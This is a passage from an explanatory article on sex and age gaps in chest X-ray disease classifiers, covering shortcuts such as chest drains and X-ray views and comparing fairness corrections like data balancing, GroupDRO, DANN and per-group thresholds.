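sex score = x₁ − x₂

Both features help to reveal the patient's sex. But if their sum and difference vary independently, women and men have the same range of disease scores, so the diagnosis doesn't use the patient's sex. If instead x₁ were higher in women and x₂ were the same in both sexes, women would have higher disease scores.

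To test whether a network trained to detect disease has features that contain information about sex, researchers freeze the network, replace its last layer and train the new layer to predict sex. In *Algorithmic encoding*, Glocker and colleagues argue that success in this test is necessary but not sufficient to show that the network uses sex in its diagnoses.

They ran it on CheXpert with several networks. The new layer predicted sex with an AUROC above 0.90 whether the frozen network had been trained to detect disease in all patients, to detect disease in men only, or to classify ordinary photographs from ImageNet. The ImageNet network had not been trained on X-rays, so it can't have learned to use a patient's sex for diagnosis.

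### Looking inside a CheXpert network

Glocker and colleagues then trained a multitask network to predict sex and race along with disease. It diagnosed no better than the ordinary network, with an AUROC of 0.86 for "No Finding" against 0.87. If sex helped with diagnosis, the multitask network might have done better.

The extra task may have added nothing because the ordinary network was already using sex. The researchers reply that sex should then be about as easy to recover from the ordinary network's features as from the multitask network's, but the AUROC was about 0.07 lower for the ordinary network. This makes heavy use of sex less likely, but a network could still use a weaker signal.

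The researchers also looked for the directions in the 1,024 features along which images varied most. In the ordinary network, images with and without disease separated mainly along the first direction. Images of women and men did not differ significantly along any of the first four directions, or in their scores for "No Finding" (p = 0.18) and pleural effusion (p = 0.24). Images of younger patients clustered near the "No Finding" images in both the features and the scores. They found this unsurprising because disease is rarer at younger ages.

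In the multitask network, sex became the largest source of variation. Disease lay mostly along the second direction of variation, where women and men did not differ significantly, and the researchers concluded that information about sex and disease was largely separate. But the network's final scores for "No Finding" (p = 0.00085) and effusion (p = 0.034) did differ between the sexes. This fits its error rates, because it classified sick women as healthy more often than it did sick men. The ordinary network did not show this gap.

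A gap appeared after an intervention that trained a network to encode sex more strongly. But the comparison involves only two networks, and the one trained this way also learned to predict race, so the gap may have had another cause.

The foundation model that Glocker and colleagues tested in *Risk of Bias* also differed from the ordinary network. *AI Chest X-ray Model Analysis Reveals Race and Sex Bias*, a 2023 press release from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that the foundation model's disease-related features differed significantly between women and men. Some models may therefore separate sex and disease information less than others do.

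### Do networks that encode more have larger gaps?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained many networks on MIMIC-CXR with different settings. They measured how well each network's features revealed sex or age, and compared this with the gap between groups in how often the network missed disease. For age, the groups were patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100.

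Networks that encoded age more strongly had larger age gaps, with a correlation of 0.82 for "No Finding" and 0.81 for cardiomegaly. The correlation between how strongly networks encoded sex and the size of their sex gap was 0.59 for pneumothorax. Differences in encoding therefore statistically account for about two thirds of the variation in those age gaps and one third in that sex gap.

The correlation for sex is fairly imprecise. Its p-value of 0.0023 corresponds to about 24 networks, and with that number the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.80. The networks also differed in their training settings, and a setting that helps a network learn more from the images could both strengthen its encoding of age and widen its age gap, without either causing the other.

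What a network encodes can't fully determine the gap either. Yang and colleagues trained a "No Finding" network on CheXpert. On images from Stanford, the rates at which it wrongly called sick women and sick men healthy differed by only 0.1 percentage points. On MIMIC-CXR images, it made this error 3.2 percentage points more often for women. The network was the same, so the larger gap must come from differences between the two sets of images and labels.

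### Changing how much a network encodes age

In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) directly changed how much information about age their networks encoded. They gave each network a second output layer that predicted age, and varied how this layer influenced the rest of the network during training. Positive settings pushed the features to encode more about age, and negative settings pushed them to encode less. With 25 settings and five random seeds, they trained 125 networks for each version of the experiment.

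The main experiment used NIH images and pleural effusion. To measure the age gap, the team calculated how quickly the odds of a positive call changed with each year of age, separately for patients with and without an effusion, and averaged the two rates. A value of 0.02 means the odds change by about 22% per decade, which would raise or lower a sensitivity of 80% by about 3 percentage points.

They repeated the experiment after removing some training images to strengthen or weaken the link between age and effusion:

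| Training data | How much older patients with an effusion were | Correlation between age encoding and age gap |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.22 |
| Link strengthened | 11.2 years | 0.67 |
| Link removed | About 0 years | −0.12 (not significant) |

Encoding age affected the age gap much more when age helped predict the label. Among networks that could estimate age with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, the gap measure was 0.0384 when the link between age and the label was strengthened and 0.0016 when it was removed. A network can therefore encode a lot of information about age and have almost no age gap.

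This is stronger evidence of causation than a correlation among networks that happened to differ. With the strengthened link, reducing the age information in the features roughly halved the gap and slightly lowered overall performance. On the original data, doing so narrowed the gap only slightly and lowered performance, so part of the narrowing might come from the networks becoming worse at diagnosis.

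Brown and colleagues used CheXpert only to study race, so they didn't measure an age effect there. But age and the "No Finding" label are closely linked in CheXpert, so training on it strongly favors networks that use age.

Using age can be appropriate, because the same shadow can mean different things in a 25-year-old and an 85-year-old. Brown and colleagues call using age shortcut learning only if it affects fairness without considerably improving performance.

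### Removing sex and age from finished features

*Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* describes a different intervention, on MIMIC-CXR. The researchers took frozen features from six foundation models and subtracted the part that a linear formula could predict from a patient characteristic. For sex, this roughly means removing the average difference between women and men from every feature. They then retrained the disease classifier and measured the average drop in its AUROC across ten findings.

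| Characteristic | How well the features reveal it | Fall in AUROC after removal |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sex | AUROC 0.942 | Under 0.001 |
| Age | 55.5% of variation explained | 0.012 |
| Heart failure | AUROC 0.774 | 0.018 |

The features predicted sex more accurately than they predicted heart failure, but removing the information about sex made almost no difference to diagnosis. The classifiers depended most on characteristics that often occur together with the findings. Heart failure, for example, can enlarge the heart and cause fluid in the lungs. The researchers caution that the removed information may include signs of disease as well as of the characteristic, so the fall in AUROC after removing age doesn't prove that a classifier used age itself.

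The result for sex also does not rule out a gap in sensitivity, because one sex's scores can shift with little change in AUROC. Suppose a model's scores are 0.18 standard deviations lower for women than for men, and sick patients of both sexes score on average 1.5 standard deviations above healthy ones. If there are as many women as men and the disease is equally common in both, this shift changes the overall AUROC by only about 0.001. But at a threshold that detects 80% of the men's cases, the model would detect only about 75% of the women's.

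In another test, the researchers removed age, heart failure and atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) together. The AUROC fell by 0.026, but the sex and age gaps in AUROC, which averaged 0.036, stayed almost the same. This is evidence that using age did not make the classifiers rank patients less accurately in some age groups. Using age could still affect sensitivity at a shared threshold, and the researchers did not remove sex in this test.

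The method also removes only information that a linear formula can capture, so a more flexible classifier could still recover sex from the altered features with an AUROC of 0.97. The researchers ran a small check on CheXpert Plus, but the result they describe is for race, not sex or age.

### Front-to-back and back-to-front views

Networks can also detect how staff took the X-ray. Patients who can stand usually get a PA view, while those confined to bed get an AP view, so AP images tend to come from sicker patients. The heart also looks larger on AP images because it is farther from the detector.

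*Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities*, a 2026 analysis of 112,104 NIH images, found that the odds of a consolidation label were more than three times as high on AP as on PA images, after adjusting for age and sex. If 4% of PA images had the label, for example, three times the odds would mean that about 11% of AP images had it. A network that recognises the view could therefore improve its predictions by giving AP images higher scores, but it would then be more likely to miss disease on PA images.

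The results for *CLARiTy* on NIH are consistent with this. At the higher image resolution, its AUROC was 0.822 for PA images and 0.803 for AP images, but 0.825 for all images together. An overall AUROC above both normally means that the model ranks sick patients above healthy ones more reliably when their images come from different views than when they come from the same view. That would happen if AP images, which more often show disease, generally scored higher. The same pattern appears for age, where the AUROC was at most 0.821 in any band, but not for sex, where it was 0.824 for women and 0.825 for men. AP images might score higher because the model recognises the view, or because they show more advanced disease.

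How large a sensitivity gap the view could create depends on how unevenly it is spread between groups:

sensitivity gap = difference in the share of AP images × difference in sensitivity between AP and PA images

This assumes that sensitivity on each view is the same in both groups, and the shares refer to images with the disease. Kale and Bajwa (2026) checked the view in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models* because a 2026 preprint by Hayden Farquhar suggested that view can affect performance. In their NIH sample, the share of AP images differed by 3.1 percentage points between the sexes and 5.8 points across age bands. Even if sensitivity were 20 points higher on AP images, differences like these would create gaps of only about 0.6 points by sex and 1.2 points by age.

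The study found no significant differences by sex or age in a sample that had the same number of images with and without each finding in every group. However, its test could reliably detect only differences of about 5 points or more. The study tested general and medical vision-language models, not classifiers trained on CheXpert.

On CheXpert, the view doesn't seem to be the main cause of the age gap. Rafferty and Rajan used only PA images, yet sensitivity was still about 13 points lower in patients under 40 than in those aged 40 to 64.

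The view could still contribute to the age gap in audits that mix views. Patients under 40 made up 19% of Rafferty and Rajan's PA sample, compared with about 14% of all CheXpert images. Young patients may therefore have PA views more often. However, the researchers discarded some images from the most common classes, which could have changed the proportions.

### Chest drains

A chest drain, used to treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), shows up clearly on an X-ray. A network can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung, and would then do worst on untreated patients, for whom a missed diagnosis is most dangerous. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, a network trained on CheXpert had an AUROC for pneumothorax of 0.85 on images with drains and 0.77 without them.

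Olesen and colleagues examined whether drains could explain the sex gap. They used drain labels that radiologists and non-experts had assigned to 972 CheXpert images and 3,543 NIH images with pneumothorax. The shares of images with a drain were:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---:|---:|
| CheXpert, with pneumothorax | 50.2% | 50.5% |
| CheXpert, without pneumothorax | 14.7% | 23.0% |
| NIH, with pneumothorax | 42.8% | 49.5% |

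Their networks gave higher pneumothorax scores to images with drains in both sexes and both datasets, whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax. This could explain why Weng and colleagues found higher AUROCs for women on CheXpert but for men on NIH. In CheXpert, men without a pneumothorax have drains more often than women without one, which causes more false positives in men. In the NIH data, men with a pneumothorax have drains more often than women with one, which makes the men's cases easier to detect.

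To test the explanation, Olesen and colleagues made drains equally common in women and men in the CheXpert test images, without changing the networks. The AUROC differed significantly between the sexes before this change (p < 0.001) but not after it (p > 0.1). The result supports the explanation, although a non-significant difference doesn't prove that the gap disappeared. The drain labels also left out images on which the labellers disagreed, and differences in patients' other diseases might account for part of the gap.

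Drains explain much less about missed disease. On CheXpert, women and men with a pneumothorax have drains almost equally often, so relying on drains should produce almost no sex gap in sensitivity. On NIH, a network that caught 90% of cases with a drain and 60% of those without would be about 2 points less sensitive in women. But the *CheXclusion* networks were 4.7 points more sensitive to pneumothorax in women on NIH, so something else, possibly chance, must have outweighed any effect of drains.

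Drains are hard to measure across all of CheXpert because the dataset has no separate label for them. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) trained a network to find them, but the network reached an AUROC of only 0.84 on 60 test images, and the researchers discarded its less certain predictions. Olesen and colleagues compared drains by sex but not by age, so their results don't show whether drains contribute to the age gap.

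They also found that the network may use heart monitor cables as a shortcut for detecting atelectasis. Among images without atelectasis, cables appeared in 95% of a sample from the group that the network handled worst and 10% of a sample from the group it handled best. Among images with atelectasis, the figures were 50% and 99%. Olesen and colleagues suggest that this shortcut might explain a sex gap in atelectasis, but they don't report how often women and men have cables.

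## Can the gaps be reduced, and at what cost?

Researchers have narrowed the gaps on CheXpert, mostly by modest amounts, but a model corrected with one hospital's data may be unfair again at another. For the patients with the worst results, elaborate training methods have done no better than balancing the training data. A separate decision threshold for each group can equalise sensitivity without retraining, but it either produces more false alarms or misses more disease in the group that had been doing better. For example, a hospital might have to accept ten to twelve more false alarms to find one more pneumothorax in women.

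### Balancing the training data

Developers can try to reduce the gaps by changing the data, the training objective (the error minimised during training) or the threshold. The simplest option is to balance the data by drawing images from the smaller groups more often, so that every group appears equally often during training. On CheXpert, balancing by sex would show each image of a woman about 1.5 times as often as each image of a man. Balancing across four age bands would show each image from a patient aged 18 to 40 nearly three times as often as one from a patient aged 60 to 80. This adds no new patients, and Gao, Hao and Zhou (2024) warn in *FairREAD* that a network may learn the peculiarities of the repeated images.

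Balancing group sizes also doesn't change the prevalence within each group, so "No Finding" would still be several times as common in young CheXpert patients as in old ones. If this difference is the main reason that models misclassify sick young patients as healthy, balancing group sizes won't fix those errors.

*Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* compared nine methods on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, with separate DenseNet-121 networks for "No Finding", pneumothorax and fracture. Some methods were designed to improve results for the worst-off group, others to equalise error rates, and one trained a separate network for each group. For the worst-off group, none did better than simple balancing on any measure. Balancing sometimes did better than ordinary training, especially in AUROC. The paper shows its CheXpert results by sex and age only in charts, but describes its detailed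 "No Finding" results on MIMIC-CXR as representative of the other tasks and datasets.

Balancing did less well in a second benchmark. *MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022) tested ten correction methods, including balancing, on ten collections of medical images. It covered over 7,000 trained models, some trained on CheXpert with patients grouped by sex or age. No method was significantly better than ordinary training, either on new images from the same source or on images from elsewhere. But the main measure was AUROC, so the benchmark could have missed a method that corrected a shift in one group's scores without changing the ranking within that group.

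Some evidence suggests that balancing doesn't remove such shifts, although it comes from a comparison by race. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* pretrained some of its encoders on equal numbers of images from each racial group. Within hospitals, the resulting models' false positive rates typically differed by 9.6 points between the groups with the highest and lowest rates, compared with 9.3 points for models whose encoder had random, untrained weights.

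### Penalising unequal scores

To change the training objective, a developer can add a penalty for treating groups differently. One method in the 2022 chest X-ray benchmark, MeanMatch, compares average scores:

total error = ordinary error + λ × difference between each group's average score and the overall average

The software compares each group's average score with the overall average, separately for patients with and without the finding. Suppose equal numbers of women and men have the finding, and their average scores are 0.55 and 0.65. Both averages are 0.05 from the overall average of 0.60, so the software adds a penalty. The developer sets λ, which controls how much this penalty counts relative to ordinary mistakes. When λ is zero, the network trains as usual on balanced data.

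The network can reduce the penalty by raising women's scores, lowering men's, or making everyone's scores more alike, including those of sick and healthy patients. A network that gives every image the same score has no gap between groups, but its scores are useless for diagnosis.

*Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* reports a similar result for racial groups, using the "No Finding" label on MIMIC-CXR. The researchers gradually increased the penalty in three methods. Strong penalties closed the gaps in both error rates, but AUROC fell sharply and no group was better off. Whenever sensitivity rose, specificity fell. Zong and colleagues call this "leveling down" and cite earlier work in which attempts to equalise image classifiers sometimes made both groups worse.

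Yang and colleagues had better results in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. For cardiomegaly on MIMIC-CXR, an ordinary network's rate of missed disease differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Two methods, GroupDRO and DANN, could close this gap with a similar overall AUROC. GroupDRO gives more weight in training to whichever group has the largest error. DANN trains a second classifier to predict the patient's group from the network's features, and trains the network to make that prediction fail.

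The studies disagree partly because they chose models differently. The 2022 benchmark kept the settings with the best AUROC in the worst-off group, which excluded strong penalties. Yang and colleagues looked for the smallest gap available at each level of AUROC, and found that accepting a slightly lower AUROC could narrow the gap a lot.

Among their networks, those with narrower gaps in error rates for "No Finding" tended to have wider gaps in calibration, which is how well a score of 30%, say, corresponds to a 30% chance. The correlation was −0.85 for age and −0.73 for sex. A doctor using one of the fairer networks would have to interpret the same score differently in a young patient and an old one. The fairer networks also had lower average precision and F1.

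*Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* points out that these methods typically change the effective threshold for one or more groups. The training penalty can therefore have much the same effect as setting separate thresholds, but the change is harder for a hospital to see or adjust.

### Two recent corrections on CheXpert

Replacing only the last part of a network takes less computation than retraining all of it. In *From Detection to Mitigation*, Mottez, Fay and colleagues (2025) kept a CheXpert-trained DenseNet-121 fixed and compressed its 1,024 features into fewer numbers that retained 95% of their variation. They then trained a new classifier on these numbers with XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. This meant training about 20,000 parameters instead of about 8 million.

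In the most successful version, the researchers also used active learning to choose the training images. They started with 15,000 images and, in each of ten rounds, added the 2,000 the model was least certain about, for a total of 35,000. They selected the classifier's settings using a score that rewarded accuracy and subtracted the gaps by sex, age and race.

Mottez and colleagues measured the gaps using the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision, the share of positive calls that are correct, over all levels of sensitivity. Before correction, this area differed by 1.6 points between women and men and by 4.1 points between patients below and above 70, averaged over cardiomegaly, lung opacity, edema and pleural effusion. They report that XGBoost with active learning reduced the sex and age gaps the most, on both CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. They chart the corrected gaps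 but don't give the values.

The age gap may not have needed correcting, because the area under the precision-recall curve depends on prevalence. A model that guesses at random has an area equal to the prevalence of the finding. The four findings were on average 6 points more common in the older group, so random guessing would have produced a 6-point age gap, larger than the 4.1 points measured. A model may have to rank the younger patients' images better than the older patients' to equalise the areas. Prevalence matters less for the sex gap, since it differed by only about half a point on average between women and men. Neither gap shows how much disease the model missed in each group.

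Sun, Li and Sun (2026), in *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, instead retrained the network to separate signs of disease from signs of the patient's group. The network produces two sets of features for each image and learns to predict the disease from one set, and age, sex and ethnicity from the other.

The training objective penalises the network when the two sets of features vary together among patients with the same disease label. A further term penalises it when patients close together in one set are also close in the other. The objective also rewards the network for giving similar disease features to patients from different groups with the same label, especially if their images show a similar pattern. After training, the researchers discard the part that predicts the patient's group, so the finished model needs only the image.

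They tested the method on 34,809 CheXpert images, dividing the patients into eight groups by sex, ethnicity (White or not) and age (under 60 or not). The equalised-odds gap in the table combines differences in sensitivity and in false positive rate. All figures are percentages or percentage points, averaged over "No Finding", cardiomegaly, pleural effusion and pneumothorax:

| Method | Equalised-odds gap | AUROC gap | Overall AUROC |
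|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary training | 15.41 | 5.95 | 83.80 |
| Balancing | 14.30 | 5.78 | 83.09 |
| GroupDRO | 12.43 | 5.42 | 82.07 |
| DANN | 15.73 | 5.56 | 81.83 |
| FairREAD | 19.44 | 6.46 | 82.08 |
| Sun and colleagues | 10.86 | 5.01 | 83.36 |

The new method reduced the equalised-odds gap by about 30% and lowered the overall AUROC by less than half a point. Every correction in the table lowered the AUROC. A classifier could still predict the patient's sex from the network's disease features with 82.5% accuracy, compared with 86.2% after ordinary training.

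The published gaps have no margins of error, and comparing the best and worst of eight groups exaggerates the true differences. If pneumothorax was as common in the test images as in all of CheXpert, an average group had about 380 cases. Even if the true sensitivity were 80% in every group, chance alone would produce a gap of about 6 points between the highest and lowest measured values. The results also don't separate sex from age, so the method may have helped with only one of them.

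### Do corrected models stay fair at another hospital?

Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, with and without corrections, and tested them on five other datasets, including CheXpert. They checked whether the models with the smallest gaps on MIMIC-CXR also had the smallest gaps on the other datasets, for each of 16 combinations of a finding and a patient characteristic, such as pleural effusion and age.

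For effusion and age, models that were fairer in Boston also tended to be fairer elsewhere, with a correlation of 0.98. But in five of the 16 combinations the correlation was negative, so the fairer models in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more it was positive but below 0.5. Overall accuracy carried over much more reliably. A hospital therefore can't assume that a model will be fair to its patients just because the developer showed that it was fair on the original data.

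The CheXpert-trained "No Finding" network had no sex gap to correct at Stanford, but on MIMIC-CXR, which comes from Boston, the rate at which it called sick patients healthy rose by 3.9 percentage points in women and only 0.8 points in men.

Yang and colleagues also tried to use only the original hospital's data to predict which models would be fair elsewhere. On average, choosing the model whose features revealed the least about the patient's group worked better than choosing the one with the smallest gap in that data. DANN, which is designed to remove that information, gave the fairest results of the methods they compared. Their p-values are too small to have come from the 42 test settings alone and probably reflect repeated resampling, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. On CheXpert, however, DANN did not reduce the equalised-odds gap in the comparison by Sun and colleagues.

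### A separate threshold for each group

A hospital can choose a different threshold for each group without changing the network. Gao and colleagues do this in the last step of FairREAD, a method that removes information about age, sex and race from the image features and then adds the patient's recorded characteristics back in. For each group, they calculate sensitivity and specificity at every possible threshold and choose the threshold where the two are closest. The software then looks up each new patient's group and applies that group's threshold.

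This rule gives two groups the same sensitivity only if the model separates sick from healthy patients equally well in both. Suppose the scores of sick and healthy patients follow bell curves of equal width, whose averages are 1.5 standard deviations apart in one group and 1.2 in the other. Sensitivity and specificity are then equal, at 77% in the first group and 73% in the second. To equalise sensitivity, the hospital would have to set a target, such as 80%, and find each group's threshold for reaching it.

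Gao and colleagues report that FairREAD reduced unfairness on CheXpert while maintaining accuracy, but in the comparison by Sun and colleagues it left a larger gap than ordinary training did. The tests differed in that Gao and colleagues had removed training images to enlarge the differences in prevalence between groups, up to about 16 points for cardiomegaly and effusion. Sun and colleagues don't say whether their version of FairREAD used separate thresholds.

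Separate thresholds are best justified for sex, because models seem to rank women's and men's images about equally well. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* recommends examining the threshold before retraining a model, but it does not test any threshold method. How well models rank images often differs by age, so a new threshold can remove only part of the problem there.

In either case, a lower threshold produces more false alarms in the group whose sensitivity it raises. Take the earlier example of a shared threshold, with sensitivities of 70.5% and 80% before rounding, and suppose the disease is pneumothorax. Bringing the first group up to 80% raises its false positive rate from 16.9% to 25.5% if its scores are merely shifted, and from 25.5% to 35.9% if the model ranks it less accurately. With the shares of CheXpert images that have a pneumothorax label, the results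 per 1,000 images would be:

| Group | Images with pneumothorax | Extra cases found | Extra false alarms, shifted scores | Extra false alarms, poorer ranking |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Women | 83 | 8 | 80 | 95 |
| Aged 18–40 | 125 | 12 | 75 | 90 |
| Over 80 | 50 | 5 | 80 | 100 |

Reducing the gaps produces 10 to 12 false alarms for each extra case found in women, 6 to 8 in patients aged 18 to 40, and about 20 in patients over 80. The rarer the disease is in a group, the more healthy patients the hospital has to flag to find one more sick one.

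A hospital that can't handle more false alarms could lower the threshold for the disadvantaged group and raise it for the other. If the two groups are the same size, have the disease equally often and differ only by a shift in their scores, this could give both a sensitivity of about 76% with the same total number of false alarms. Sensitivity would rise by about 5 points in the disadvantaged group and fall by about 4 in the other. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether equality justifies missing disease in patients whom the model would otherwise have diagnosed.

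For "No Finding", reducing the number of missed patients also means clearing fewer healthy ones. In the earlier example, the model classified 25% of sick patients aged 18 to 40 as healthy, against 3% of those over 80. A stricter threshold for young patients could reduce their rate to 3%, but the model would then clear only 33% of the healthy ones instead of 80%. Per 1,000 young patients at Stanford, where most have some disease label, the model would miss about 175 fewer sick patients and needlessly flag about 95 more healthy ones. In MIMIC-CXR, where 63% of images from young patients have the "No Finding" label, the same change in error rates would mean about 80 fewer missed patients and about 300 more healthy ones flagged. The correction could therefore be worthwhile at one hospital but not at the other.

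Each group also needs enough cases to set its threshold. To estimate a sensitivity of 80% to within 5 percentage points, a hospital needs about 250 positive cases. At the rate of pneumothorax among CheXpert patients over 80, finding that many takes roughly 5,000 images of patients in that age group, and more if many come from the same patients. Dividing patients by both sex and age multiplies the number of images needed. Gao and colleagues warn that separate thresholds can become extreme and may work badly on new data.

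Correcting the gaps can do harm if the labels are wrong. If radiologists overlooked fainter disease in women, the model would look more sensitive in women than it is. A hospital that equalised the measured sensitivities would then raise the threshold for women and miss more of their disease. Thresholds for the oldest patients could also be unreliable, since their "No Finding" labels seem to be the least accurate.

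Finally, the software needs the patient's group as an input to classify the image. Hospitals usually record age and sex, so this is seldom an obstacle, but age bands create arbitrary boundaries. With a cut-off at 60, patients aged 59 and 60 could have identical X-rays and scores, yet the model would classify only one as sick. A threshold that changed gradually with age would avoid the jump, but the hospital would still need enough cases at every age to set it.

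### Thresholds by view

A hospital can also set thresholds without using information about the patient's group. William Lotter reports in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* that choosing a separate threshold for each X-ray view, front to back or back to front, reduced a difference in underdiagnosis between racial groups. The method can help if a model scores the two views differently and one group has more images of one view. Hospitals normally record the view, and each view has far more images than a narrow age band, so its threshold is easier to set.

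It would probably do little for the sex and age gaps, which researchers have also found among patients X-rayed from the same direction.
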